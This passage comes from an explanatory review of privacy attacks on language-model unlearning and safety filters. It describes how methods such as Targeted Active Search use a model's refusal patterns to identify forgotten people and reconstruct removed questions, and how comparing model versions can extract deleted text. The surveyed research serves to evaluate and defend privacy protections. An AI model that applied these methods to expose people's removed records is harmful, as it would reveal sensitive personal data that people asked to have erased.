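*Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* (2026) studied filters that learn from examples instead of using a list. The attacks could reveal whether a conversation was among those examples, including conversations from people in vulnerable situations. Adding noise when the classifier was in use reduced the leak, but filtering by content didn't work as a defence.

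A trained classifier may treat its own examples only slightly differently from similar text, so a little noise can hide the difference. This is much harder for a memorisation filter with an exact list, because the filter is designed to treat listed and unlisted text as differently as possible.

Suppose the filter blocks a random 10% of harmless text to create some doubt. For $\varepsilon=1$, it could block a listed sequence with at most $e$ times that probability, or about 27%, so nearly three quarters of listed text would get through. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, it could block only about 11% of listed text. So a filter can't both reliably block a secret list and give a meaningful guarantee of differential privacy, unless it also blocks most other text. Debenedetti and colleagues leave open the problem of combining filters with differential privacy.

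### When the training data are public

Much of this matters little for Copilot, because its filter compares suggestions with public code and GitHub is willing to show users where a match came from. GitHub doesn't include private repositories in the index, so any secret keys in it have already been published. Debenedetti and colleagues chose Copilot partly for this reason.

A filter that covers exactly the training data can show an author that a company trained on a particular book, which could matter in a copyright case. If the filter uses an index of everything public instead, a match shows only that the text was public.

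Public material also doesn't always stay public. GitHub notes that its search may return matches to code that the owner has deleted or moved since the last update. If somebody takes down a repository because it contains a password, the filter could still match the code for several months.

A filter poses a bigger risk when its list contains only text that people asked to have removed, because a match then shows that somebody made a request, even if the text itself has been widely published. A filter that covers all of a model's training data doesn't reveal this, because it treats every document alike.

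## Models trained to refuse what they have forgotten

A model that has learned to refuse has no separate list to probe, so an outsider sees only which questions it answers and which it declines. The clinic's employee could easily exploit this because they already had a neighbour's name to try. Someone with no name in mind would have to work out from the refusals alone what the developer wanted the model to forget. In September 2026, Au and colleagues showed that this is possible, at least with small models and invented data.

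The attacker sees only the text of the model's replies. The attacker also has the retained prompts, which are questions from outside the forget set, but not the forget set or any earlier version of the model. The goals are to identify the forgotten person or pair of companies and to reconstruct the questions about them that the developer wanted the model to forget.

The attack works only if the forgotten name also appears in the retained prompts. Au and colleagues argue that this is realistic because unlearning usually removes only someone's private details. At the clinic, the assistant might still discuss Rosa Lind's appointments but not her epilepsy. If the clinic had removed everything about her, the attacker would have to find her name elsewhere, for example on an appointment list.

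### From ordinary questions to a suspect

The attack, Targeted Active Search (TAS), starts by splitting the retained prompts into names and templates, so the attacker can put any name into any template. The researchers kept the 30 of 74 merged templates for TOFU's invented authors that have short factual answers. A refusal is easier to tell from an answer when the answer should be short.

A program gives each reply a refusal score between 0 and 1, and replies that score at least 0.5 count as refusals. The program searches for phrases such as "I don't know" and compares the reply's meaning with 21 standard refusals. It ignores statements such as "there is no information about her pseudonyms", which may be the correct answer.

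TAS keeps two totals for each name, one for refusals and one for answers, and both start at 1. A refusal adds 4 to the first total and an answer adds 1 to the second. TAS estimates how suspicious the name is by dividing the refusal total by the sum of the two. The estimate starts at 50% and moves to 83% after one refusal or 33% after one answer. After one refusal and two answers, it is 63%.

Refusals count for more because the model rarely refuses questions about other names but still answers some questions about a forgotten name. This weighting is a rougher version of the clinic's odds calculation, using a fixed weight instead of measured refusal rates.

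Each template has a similar estimate, but it falls when the model refuses and rises when the model answers. TAS therefore soon stops using a question that the model refuses to answer about anyone.

If a question names two companies, TAS divides the credit for a refusal according to how strongly each is already suspected of having been forgotten. With estimates of 60% and 20%, the first company would get 3 of the 4 points. If the model answers, that counts in full as evidence that neither company was forgotten.

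The attacker has a fixed budget of questions, and TAS spends it in three stages:

- Up to 20% goes on a first pass that covers a wide range of names.
- At least 70% goes on Thompson sampling. Before each question, TAS picks a random refusal rate for every name from the range that fits the replies so far, and asks about the name with the highest one. This is usually a name that has already drawn refusals. Sometimes it is a name with few questions so far, for which a high rate is still plausible.
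- The last 10% is a confirmation round. By this stage the leading suspect may have had 30 questions and the runner-up only two, which makes their estimates hard to compare. TAS therefore puts the same questions to each of the top suspects and ranks them by their average refusal score.

Finally, TAS puts the winning name into every template, asks all of those questions and keeps the ones that the model refuses.

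### Three targets, found every time

Au and colleagues tested Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B and Gemma-7B, three freely available models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used DPO, NPO and LUNAR in turn to make each model forget, and ran each test with three random seeds. They used TOFU and two other benchmarks, DUSK and PISTOL. In DUSK, the forget set and retain set share some knowledge. Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2024) built PISTOL to study unlearning when facts are connected, as when several contracts involve the same company.

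| Benchmark | Forgotten target | Possible questions | Questions asked | Prompt recall | Prompt precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUSK | Roland Lancaster | 1,278 | 285 | 0.861 | 0.680 |
| PISTOL | Wnzatj SAS and Jzrcws SA | 18,216 | 868 | 0.954 | 0.658 |
| TOFU | Jaime Vasquez | 804,138 | 2,488 | 0.873 | 0.576 |

TAS identified the right target in every run. Recall is the share of forgotten prompts that TAS recovered, and precision is the share of its reconstructed prompts that matched the forget set. The question counts come from a version that stops once one suspect is clearly ahead. Recall and precision come from runs that used the full budget of 500, 1,000 or 5,000 questions, but stopping early preserved the results.

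The figure of 804,138 makes the search look more efficient than it was, because it counts 223 names in all 3,606 original templates, whereas TAS used only 30. Trying every name in those 30 would take 6,690 questions, so most of the reduction came from merging and discarding templates before the search began. The search then cut the 6,690 by 63%. Its smaller contribution should not reassure a developer much, because a short script could ask all 6,690 questions.

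The leak also doesn't depend much on the details of TAS. UCB, a standard search method, found the target in 85% to 93% of runs, depending on the benchmark, with the same budget and refusal detector. With TOFU's original, unmerged templates and 5,000 questions, TAS still found the author in every run on both Llama models, but in only half the runs on Gemma.

A prompt counts as "recovered" if it is about the same person and topic as a forgotten one. Another language model judged the matches, and it accepted "When was Jaime Vasquez born?" as a match for a forgotten question about whether the details of his birth are documented. In the clinic, an attacker might learn that the removed questions were about Rosa Lind's seizures, but not what the exact questions were.

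Precision was lower: about a third of the reconstructed prompts were wrong on DUSK and PISTOL, and about two fifths on TOFU. For instance, TAS listed a question about veterinary themes in Vasquez's books, which matched nothing in the forget set. Au and colleagues consider such errors less important than missed prompts, since the attacker wants to expose as much as possible. But the errors could hurt the person concerned. If the assistant's refusals about epilepsy spread to questions about alcohol, the employee might conclude that Rosa Lind had asked the clinic to hide a drinking problem.

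### Hidden answers, visible questions

Researchers often test forgetting by asking the model the forgotten questions and measuring how many words of the true answer appear in the reply. A score of 0 means none do. The table shows this overlap alongside the results of the attack, averaged over the three benchmarks.

| Method | Prompt recall | Prompt precision | Answer overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.966 | 0.586 | 0.227 |
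| NPO | 0.943 | 0.530 | 0.041 |
| LUNAR | 0.780 | 0.799 | 0.124 |

On PISTOL, the NPO models' answer overlap was zero, yet TAS recovered 96% of the forgotten prompts. A developer who relied on answer overlap, the usual test, would have concluded that the contract was completely hidden. That test covers only the forgotten questions, but the attacker finds the target by comparing the model's replies to those questions with its replies to other questions.

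Worse forgetting does not make the target harder to find. The DPO models had an average overlap of 0.443 on TOFU, so they still revealed much of the forgotten material, yet TAS recovered all of the forgotten prompts. LUNAR's refusals stayed closer to the forgotten questions, so TAS reconstructed fewer wrong prompts but missed more of the right ones.

The zero also describes only the text that the NPO models wrote. They still scored 0.507 on PISTOL on a separate measure of the probability they assigned to the forgotten answers, so the information was probably still in the weights.

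Some researchers have treated a clear refusal as a sign of good unlearning. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), who introduced LUNAR, argued that a model should state plainly that it can't answer. They measured this by comparing the meaning of its replies with a set of desirable refusals. TAS uses nearly the same measurement to find forgotten questions, and three of LUNAR's creators later helped develop the attack. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026), which covers models that handle images as well as text, still aims for selective refusal and calls it "honest ignorance".

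### Does NPO make a model refuse?

The NPO result is harder to interpret than the others because NPO doesn't train a model to refuse. Shen and colleagues asked Llama2-7B models for the date of a contract between two companies, the same two that Au and colleagues later used. The true answer was 06-02-1998.

- The NPO model gave 05-09-2019.
- A model retrained without the contract gave 05-09-2002.
- The DPO model replied that it wasn't sure what the question meant.
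- The LUNAR model replied that it could not determine the date.

TAS looks for refusals, so it would be unlikely to flag an invented date. The NPO models that Au and colleagues tested must have refused fairly often for the attack to work, but the researchers give no sample replies and don't explain the difference.

Other tests suggest that NPO's behaviour varies. In *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026), a variant of NPO refused 38.4% of questions about forgotten material and 9.8% of harmless ones. But *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) found little sign of refusals from most methods other than DPO. It paired replies about forgotten TOFU authors with replies about authors who had never been in the data, then used a simple check for refusal wording to pick out the reply about the forgotten author. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. For DPO, the check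 was right 61% of the time with a 1-billion-parameter model, 73% with 3 billion parameters and 88% with 8 billion.

Tiwary and colleagues asked whether a forgotten author looks different from an unknown author, which is like comparing a removed patient with an unknown person. TAS instead compares the removed patient with other patients, so a model might do well on the first comparison and still fail the second.

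So it is unclear how often NPO leads to refusals. But the broader finding doesn't depend on NPO. On DUSK, the DPO models' answer overlap was only 0.010, and TAS recovered 92% of the forgotten prompts.

### Refusing more than necessary

On PISTOL, models that were supposed to forget one contract also refused questions about neighbouring contracts, or about the same two companies in reverse order. These extra refusals made it harder, but still possible, to identify the contract that the models were meant to forget.

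Suppose the forgotten contract is between companies X and Y, and a model refuses 90% of questions about X and Y, 60% of questions about X and any other company, and 2% of the rest. The refusals soon point to X. If the confirmation round asks the same 20 questions about each of five suspect pairs that include X, the real pair will draw about 18 refusals and each of the others about 12. To hide Y, the model would have to refuse equally often whichever company appeared with X, but X would still stand out. Hiding X as well would require refusing questions about every company.

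Collateral refusals can also make an exhaustive search get the wrong answer. The search on PISTOL asked all 18,216 questions but ranked the right pair first in only 89% of cases. This can happen if some templates make the model refuse questions about almost anyone. Suppose six templates are informative and four are not. The model refuses seven questions about the real pair, on all six informative templates and one of the others. It refuses eight about a neighbouring pair, on four informative templates and all four others, so the neighbouring pair ranks higher. TAS uses misleading templates less and spends extra questions on the closest rivals.

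Asking about the right target is therefore not enough to identify it. On TOFU, a search that asked 5,000 random questions asked about Vasquez in every run but named him in only 19%. On PISTOL, a greedy search that always pursued the strongest suspect so far asked about the right pair in 85% of runs but ranked it first in only 30%, because it got stuck on the first group of collateral refusals. Even TAS never got above 75% on PISTOL without its confirmation round, however much of the budget it used.

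Collateral refusals can be rare overall but more common on some topics than others. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports a test of 400 questions close to topics that a model had forgotten, each asked in ten wordings. Of the 4,000 replies, 4.2% were refusals or garbled repetitions of refusal words. The rate was 0.5% for questions about space missions and 9.0% for questions related to the Cod Wars, the fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland. All the refusals came from 12% of the questions.

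None of the replies was "No idea", the exact phrase the researchers had trained the model to give about forgotten topics. If the model used that phrase for those topics, anyone who noticed could tell the intended refusals from the stray ones by their wording. Varying the wording would remove that clue, but Au and colleagues doubt that it would stop TAS, which also uses the meaning of each reply and combines many replies.

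Reducing unnecessary refusals can also make each remaining refusal stronger evidence of forgetting. With the method proposed in *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning*, the model refuses 3.4% of harmless questions and 19.1% of forgotten ones, compared with 9.8% and 38.4% for the NPO variant. A refusal is therefore 5.6 times as likely for a forgotten question as for a harmless one, compared with 3.9 times for the NPO variant. But because refusals are rarer overall, an observer would need about one and a half times as many questions to become equally confident, if the replies are independent.

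### When the model has forgotten two people

An attacker normally doesn't know how many names the developer removed. TAS estimates the number by ranking the suspects by refusal rate and cutting the list at the largest gap. If the rates are 90%, 80%, 20% and 15%, the largest gap comes after the second name, so the estimate is two names.

Au and colleagues tested this with two pairs of people from DUSK and two from TOFU, using nine runs per pair and the same budgets as before. TAS ranked the two forgotten people above everyone else in all 36 runs, but often cut the list in the wrong place.

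| Forgotten pair | Runs reporting two names | Runs reporting one | Runs reporting three | Prompt recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUSK, first pair | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0.969 |
| DUSK, second pair | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.824 |
| TOFU, first pair | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.590 |
| TOFU, second pair | 7 | 1 | 1 | 0.972 |

TAS reported the right number in 26 of the 36 runs, too few in six and too many in four. These mistakes would matter less to an attacker who can see the ranking and investigate the next name on the list. But nobody has tested the method on nearly as many targets as the clinic's 40 patients. With more targets, each would get a smaller share of the questions, and the attacker could cut the list in more wrong places.

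### Attacks that start with more

Most related attacks need something that TAS does not. *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) reports identifying items in the forget set with up to 99% accuracy, but the attacker chooses from a supplied list of candidates. The attack in *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (2024) checks whether a given text was in the forget set by querying the model both before and after unlearning.

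*TRACE* (2026) describes an attack that recovers forgotten text without needing candidate texts to test. The attacker has the model's weights from before and after unlearning, both of which companies may keep so that they can audit a change or undo it. The attacker first finds the tokens whose stored representations changed during unlearning. A search then combines these tokens into sentences that are much more probable under the old model than under the new one. On TOFU, with Llama2-7B and NPO, the attack fully recovered about 94% of the forgotten samples. A company can prevent this attack by keeping its old models private, but that doesn't stop attacks that need only the new model's replies.

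*Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) also uses only the new model. It studies classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed set of categories, and infers which category the model has forgotten. Even its most limited attacker sees the probability that the model gives each category, whereas TAS works with text.

### How far the results carry

The perfect score in the main experiment is less impressive than it looks from the number of runs, because every run on a benchmark had the same target. Au and colleagues varied the models, the unlearning methods and the random seeds, but tested only three targets, plus the four pairs. Other targets might be harder to find, particularly people with few retained questions about them.

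As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication, a reply or a test on a commercial model. Commercial models are much larger, and they also decline questions for unrelated reasons, such as protecting private individuals, which would add stray refusals. The DPO results from Tiwary and colleagues hint that refusals may become more revealing as models grow, but they cover only one method and one benchmark. Information about real people is also much messier than information about the fictional authors in TOFU, who each have a tidy set of questions and answers.

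A real attacker is unlikely to have the developer's retained prompts. This would hardly hinder the clinic employee, who knows the patients' names and what staff usually ask about them. It would be a much bigger obstacle with a general chatbot, where the removed name could be almost anyone's. Even then, an attacker could start with a list of people likely to have asked for removal, such as everyone named in a particular set of court cases.

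Au and colleagues didn't test any defence. A provider could limit the number of questions or watch for accounts that send thousands of similar ones. But on DUSK, 100 questions about 71 names were enough to find the target every time, and an attacker could spread those over several days or accounts. The researchers suggest making replies about forgotten and ordinary material indistinguishable, but don't say how.

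Tiwary and colleagues have tested a defence that might help, though they didn't test it against TAS. The original model stays in service and drafts each reply. If the unlearned model assigns a draft a much lower probability than the original model does, the system rejects it, and the original model writes another without the rejected draft's main words. In one set of tests on TOFU, an observer's advantage over guessing ranged from 10 to 37 percentage points across 11 unlearning methods without the defence, and from 11 to 15 with it. The defence therefore helped the leakiest methods a lot but didn't improve the least leaky ones.

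Suppressing words could also have the same weakness as a memorisation filter, because an employee who asks about Rosa Lind often enough might notice that epilepsy is the only condition the assistant never names.

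## Traces left by models that do not refuse

If the clinic instead trains the assistant to answer questions about Rosa Lind's illness with a fluent wrong answer, such as migraine, an attack that counts refusals would find nothing. But the training has still changed how the model handles that one record, and the change may show in its answers, in the probabilities it assigns to possible answers or in its weights.

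### Finding one forgotten question

*Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* covers 258 unlearned models and reports 99% accuracy, which depends on having the models' weights. In *FUMA*, a Stanford project version of the same work, Mou, Deepak and colleagues give separate results for each kind of access.

Researchers made Llama2-7B forget one question and its answer at a time. Some questions were about TOFU's invented authors, and others about real celebrities the model knew from pre-training. The attacker sees five questions without their answers and has to pick the one the model forgot. The abstract mentions four unlearning methods, but in the project version the researchers compared four at the start and then used only gradient difference, which raises the model's error on the forgotten answer while training it to keep its other answers.

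A model that has been made to forget something but does not refuse tends to make plausible mistakes. One model still gave Evelyn Desmet's correct birthplace, Brussels, after 600 rounds of training, but after 700 it gave Montreal.

| What the attacker uses | Right first guess, questions on mixed topics | Right first guess, questions on the same topic |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random guess) | 20.0% | 20.0% |
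| Text of the answers, judged by GPT-4 | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Token probabilities | 22.7% | 20.7% |
| Weights: size of the gradient | 40.5% | 34.6% |
| Weights: gradient in the adapter relative to the rest | 99.0% | 99.0% |

The attacks on text and probabilities did little better than guessing. With 50 candidates instead of five, the probability attack almost never picked the right question.

The gradient measures how much the model's error on a question would change if its weights moved slightly. Unlearning raises the error on one question but not on similar ones, so Mou and colleagues suggest that the error forms a steep bump at the forgotten question, where the gradient is large. The error alone is a less reliable sign of forgetting, because the model can have a higher error on a hard question it never forgot than on an easy one it did forget.

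To get to 99%, the attacker also needs to see the adapter, a small set of extra weights that the researchers trained while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. With that access, the attack was still right 98% of the time when there were 1,000 candidates. When it had no list of candidates, the attack picked the three most likely celebrities and then searched the questions about them. It found the right question out of 2,878 for 27 of the 30 models.

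But anyone who can tell the adapter from the rest of the model can also switch it off and restore the model's original answers. A developer with something to hide would merge the adapter into the other weights before releasing the model. An attack that used only the gradients outside the adapter was right 33% of the time, which is probably closer to the accuracy an attack would have on a merged model.

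The target was easier to find when a model had been made to forget more about the topic. Forgetting 20 questions instead of one widened the gap between the top-ranked and second-ranked questions about twentyfold.

These results favour the clinic when the employee sees only text. But they aren't conclusive, because GPT-4 saw only one answer to each question, while the employee can ask about Rosa Lind repeatedly and may already know something about her.

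### Telling that a model has forgotten something

Detecting that a model has forgotten something is easier than finding out what it forgot. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to tell unlearned models from the originals. They report over 90% accuracy, even on questions unrelated to the forgotten material. They tested two unlearning methods, NPO and RMU. RMU pushes the model's activations on forgotten topics towards a fixed random pattern.

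Detection accuracy depends on the unlearning method and on what the observer can see. According to Papernotes' summary of *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, NPO on Zephyr-7B was detectable from text alone with 99% to 100% accuracy. For RMU on the same model, accuracy was only 54% on text from general-knowledge questions, where guessing would give 50%. Wizwand's *RMU Unlearning Detection on MMLU (test)* lists 79% for Llama-3.1-8B, 77% for Qwen2.5-14B and 96% for Yi-34B, so the largest model was the easiest to detect. An observer who could see the activations would generally detect RMU more than 90% of the time.

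NPO is easier to detect than RMU because it damages the model's writing in general. RMU makes a narrower change. After unlearning with RMU, Yi-34B could answer a question about clustering algorithms correctly and with a sensible explanation, and a person reading that answer would see no sign of the unlearning.

An outsider would struggle to build such a classifier, because it needs training examples of output from both the original and the unlearned model. The examples also have to cover general topics. When the researchers trained the Llama classifier only on questions about hazardous topics, its accuracy on general questions fell from 79% to 52%. Some classifiers worked reasonably well on models they had not been trained on, but the one for Llama did not.

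The clinic's staff would learn little from this if they already knew that the clinic removes records on request. It matters more when a developer has removed something without announcing it, because an attacker learns which model to examine. According to Papernotes, the attacker could then use simple statistics of the model's output to determine, with over 70% accuracy, whether a given question belonged to the forget set.

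### Forgetting too much

Unlearning can also overshoot. A model's error is usually lower on text it trained on than on text it has never seen. Unlearning raises the error on the forgotten text, eventually to the level of unseen text. If training continues past that point, the error on the forgotten text rises above that level, and the text stands out again.

*Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) tracked this round by round in a language model. After two rounds, the model's errors on forgotten random strings largely overlapped with its errors on unseen ones, and the attack became much less successful. In later rounds the two sets of errors separated again, and the attack identified the forgotten strings with 100% accuracy. Errors on forgotten personal details moved slowly towards those on unseen text, and the attack was still nearly 80% accurate after ten rounds. Stopping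 after two rounds would have helped hide the random strings but left the personal details exposed.

Over-forgetting can reveal what information was removed as well as whom it was about. Suppose the clinic's assistant shows its probabilities, and gives each of the ten conditions about 10% for a patient it has no information about. For Rosa Lind, unlearning has pushed epilepsy down to 0.01%, leaving the other nine at about 11% each. The employee can see that somebody removed her epilepsy diagnosis.

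If the assistant shows only text, the employee can still notice that it never names epilepsy. In 50 random guesses about an unknown patient, there is only about a 5% chance that at least one of the ten conditions would never appear.

### Damage around the target

Unlearning often damages knowledge that nobody meant to remove. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, call the resulting gaps knowledge holes. They wrote harmless questions using keywords from the forgotten material. For example, if the model had to forget how to mix two chemicals into a bomb, a question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. Another language model then scored the answers from 1 to 10.

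| Unlearning method | Harmless nearby questions scoring 1 | General knowledge score before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, kept close to the original on retained data | 75.2% | 0.535 → 0.516 |
| RMU | 45.7% | 0.585 → 0.574 |
| Gradient ascent with mismatched answers | 38.5% | 0.535 → 0.512 |
| NPO with training on retained data | 31.7% | 0.535 → 0.536 |

None of the original models' answers to these questions scored 1. The general knowledge test barely registered the damage. (RMU had a different base model and forget set, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the others.)

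The most quoted figure from this research is that the RMU model's answers got the lowest score on 98.7% of another set of questions. The researchers trained a program to search for questions that the unlearned model answered badly and kept the worst ones, so the high figure mainly shows that the search worked and isn't a general failure rate. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) has preliminary evidence of similar holes in models that also handle images.

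An observer could try to locate the forgotten material by asking ordinary questions on many topics and noting which answers are incoherent. If the clinic's assistant wrote nonsense whenever anyone mentioned seizures, the employee would have a good clue. Ko and colleagues didn't test this method, but they found holes in the models' knowledge of topics that seemed unrelated to the forgotten material, which would mislead an observer.

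Repairing the holes is difficult. One repair eliminated the lowest scores on nearby questions, but the model again gave harmful answers to 90% of the questions it had been made to forget. A gentler approach added the failed questions to the retain set and repeated the unlearning. The share of nearby questions with the lowest score started at 38.5% and was 8.1%, 65.2% and 27.6% after the first, second and third rounds. Each round also created new holes elsewhere, so developers who repair the damage they can see may only be moving it.

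### Comparing two versions

An observer who has an earlier version of the model can compare the two. When Mou and colleagues tested their forgotten questions using only the unlearned model's error, they picked the right one out of five 20% of the time, no better than chance. Subtracting the original model's error raised this to 49%. The subtraction removes the main source of confusion, which is that some questions are difficult for both models.

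Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, used the same idea to extract the removed text itself, even after exact unlearning. Write $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ for the probabilities that the two versions give to the next token, and $q$ for the attacker's estimate of its probability in the removed data. The attacker computes

$$\log q=\log p_{\text{new}}+w\,(\log p_{\text{old}}-\log p_{\text{new}})$$

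and picks the token with the highest result. In words, the attacker starts from the new model, moves towards the old one and, because $w$ is greater than 1, keeps going past it. The reasoning is that the old model is roughly the new model plus some influence from the removed text. Exaggerating the difference brings out that influence.

Suppose the clinic retrains its assistant without Rosa Lind's history, and both the old and new versions complete the sentence "Rosa Lind takes tablets for". With $w=2$, $q$ is proportional to $p_{\text{old}}^2/p_{\text{new}}$.

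| Next word | Old model | New model | Attacker's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| migraine | 40% | 50% | 14% |
| epilepsy | 30% | 5% | 78% |
| asthma | 30% | 45% | 9% |

The old model alone would have answered "migraine", because it had learned Rosa's history too weakly for "epilepsy" to be its top answer. But comparing it with the new model shows that removing the history lowered the probability of "epilepsy" more than that of any other word.

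The formula can also give nonsense tokens high scores. A token with a probability of one in a million in the old model and one in ten trillion in the new one would score higher than "epilepsy". The attacker therefore considers only tokens that are reasonably likely in the old model, by default at least 1/100,000 as likely as the most likely one.

Wu and colleagues gave the attack the first half of each removed passage and counted how often it recovered the second half in full. They tested it on the benchmarks TOFU, MUSE (news articles and books) and WMDP (hazardous knowledge).

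| Data | Model | New version alone | Old version alone | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE | Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| MUSE | Llama2-7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| TOFU | Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| TOFU | Llama2-7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| WMDP | Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| WMDP | Llama2-7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

Having both versions of the model more than doubled the success rate in two cases, but raised it by only about a seventh for Llama2-7B on MUSE, the case with the most leakage. The researchers found that the gain shrinks as the old model memorises more of the text, because less is left to uncover.

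The attack requires considerable access. The attacker needs the beginning of each passage and token probabilities from the model before and after the removal. Anyone who has downloaded both sets of weights can get the probabilities. With a commercial service, the service must offer them, and the attacker must have saved them for the right passages before the removal. The attacker also has to choose $w$, whose best value was 2.0 for Phi-1.5 and 1.4 for Llama2-7B.

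The experiments also compared two unusually similar models. Wu and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning but not the pre-training, and the two versions differed only in whether their data included the forget set, which was 10% of the total. A company's next model usually differs from the last in many other ways, which would probably make the comparison harder. The conference version of the paper, *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*, puts more stress on the assumption that both versions are exposed.

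Comparing a model before and after approximate unlearning can also reveal what was removed. The attack in *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* can work with a single confidence score from each version. A variant that uses both sets of weights reconstructed removed texts with over 80% accuracy.

### The people whose data stayed in

Comparing versions of a model from before and after a removal can also expose people who never asked for their data to be removed. Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, trained image classifiers, retrained them without some of the images and tried to identify the images that remained in the training data. On one dataset, TinyImageNet, a standard attack identified 72% of the remaining images before the removal and 83% or 86% afterwards (the paper's tables differ). An attack that compared both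 versions identified 95%.

These percentages don't account for false alarms, so an attack that labelled every image as training data would score 100%. A stricter test required the attack to classify each image as forgotten, retained or never seen. With both versions, it scored 92.5% on TinyImageNet but 59% on another dataset, where guessing would score 33%.

*Dual-View Inference Attack* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explains why comparing the model before and after unlearning helps an attacker. The model has partly memorised the images it retains, so its predictions about them stay stable when other images are removed. Its predictions about unseen images change more because they rest on general patterns. According to the paper's theorem, seeing both versions of the model gives an attacker extra information exactly when the size of this change is distributed differently for retained and unseen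 data.

In one scenario, the attacker is a person who requests removal. A former patient could ask a clinic's assistant the same questions before and after having their own record removed, and might learn which of their acquaintances are still patients there. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) found that many retained items became less private after unlearning, though it tested this on an image classifier.

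It is unclear how far this applies to large language models. Fu and colleagues report that their attack also worked on a language model, but Mou and colleagues point out that membership inference generally fails on large models' pre-training data, because those models are trained on an enormous amount of text and process each piece about once. A model that a clinic has fine-tuned repeatedly on a small set of records would be more exposed.

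### What the usual tests compare

TOFU's forget-quality test compares an unlearned model with a retrained one. For each forgotten question, it computes the probability each model assigns to some wrong answers relative to the right one. A statistical test then checks whether the distribution of these ratios differs between the two models. A high score means the test found no clear difference.

The test compares the ratios as a group, so it can miss differences in individual answers. If the retrained model has ratios of 0.2 and 0.8 on two questions and the unlearned model has 0.8 and 0.2, the two distributions are identical even though the ratios differ on both questions. With few questions, the test may also miss a real difference between the distributions. A good result doesn't guarantee readable text either. Mou and colleagues found that Phi-1.5 did well on TOFU's measures after unlearning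 but wrote nonsense.

MUSE includes a privacy-leakage score based on membership inference. It measures how often a random forgotten passage looks more familiar to the model than a random passage that was never in the data. This quantity, called the AUC, is 0.5 if the two groups look alike. The score is

$$\frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}}-\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}$$

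and the ideal is zero. Dividing by the retrained model's figure helps because the two groups of passages may differ for other reasons. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) warns about such differences, for example when the passages come from different periods.

The score is an average, so it can hide patients who are still exposed. If two of the clinic's 40 removed patients were completely exposed and the other 38 perfectly hidden, the AUC would be 0.525, only 5% from ideal. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel. If the model still remembered 20 of the patients and had over-forgotten the other 20, so that their records were less familiar to it than any unseen record, the AUC would be exactly 0.5, a perfect score, even though an observer could pick out all 40.

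Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, designed a test called RULI to look at items one by one. It asks two separate questions:

- Can an attacker with only the unlearned model tell whether an item was removed or was never in the data? This measures privacy.
- Can the developer tell whether the model's response to an item comes from the unlearned model or a retrained one? This measures how well the unlearning worked.

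RULI trains many similar models with and without each item, records how they respond to it, and calculates which case makes the observed response more likely. It also concentrates on the items that are easiest to detect, because most items in a random sample are safe. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it detected up to 54% of targeted seven-token sequences that a language model had supposedly forgotten. At the clinic, a detection with the resulting likelihood ratio of 54 would raise the chance that the neighbour is on the removal list from 0.4% to 18%.

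A related test in *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* plants mislabelled texts, such as "I love this movie so much!" marked as negative, and then removes them. A model is unlikely to reproduce such a label unless it trained on it, so any trace is easy to see. The test detected over 70% of the removed texts with an error rate below 0.1%. Ordinary records stand out less, so this result is closer to a worst case than to a typical patient's risk.

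Testing items individually takes a lot of computation. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* notes that the best membership attacks can need hundreds of extra models, which is impractical for large language models. The results would also have to stay private, because a list of the most detectable patients is sensitive.

RULI's attacker and the TOFU and MUSE scores don't use the model from before the removal. A retrained model matches the standard in all three tests, but Wu and colleagues extracted text by comparing retrained models with the models from before the removal. The tests also leave out the comparison that the clinic's employee made between forgotten people and retained ones.

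## Rules that treat a whole category alike

The clinic's employee can pick out the 40 removed patients because the assistant treats them differently from the other 9,960. The most direct remedy is for the assistant to decline all questions about anyone's treatment. It would then decide whether to answer based on the kind of question, which the employee can see, without consulting the removal list.

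Write $F$ for the clinic's actual list and $F'$ for any other list it might have had. For every question $q$, the rule has to satisfy

$$\Pr(\text{refusal}\mid q,F)=\Pr(\text{refusal}\mid q,F').$$

This makes the refusal simulatable, because the employee could have predicted it from the question and the published rule. Its likelihood ratio is 1, so the chance that the neighbour is on the list stays at 0.4% however many times the assistant refuses. When the assistant refused selectively, two refusals could raise that chance to 97%.

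The rule also has to cover people who aren't in the clinic's records, so that a refusal doesn't show that someone is a patient.

The drawback is that the assistant also withholds answers about 9,960 people who did not ask for this, or 249 for each person it protects. If the staff mainly use the assistant to look up treatments, they have little reason to keep it.

### Drawing the category

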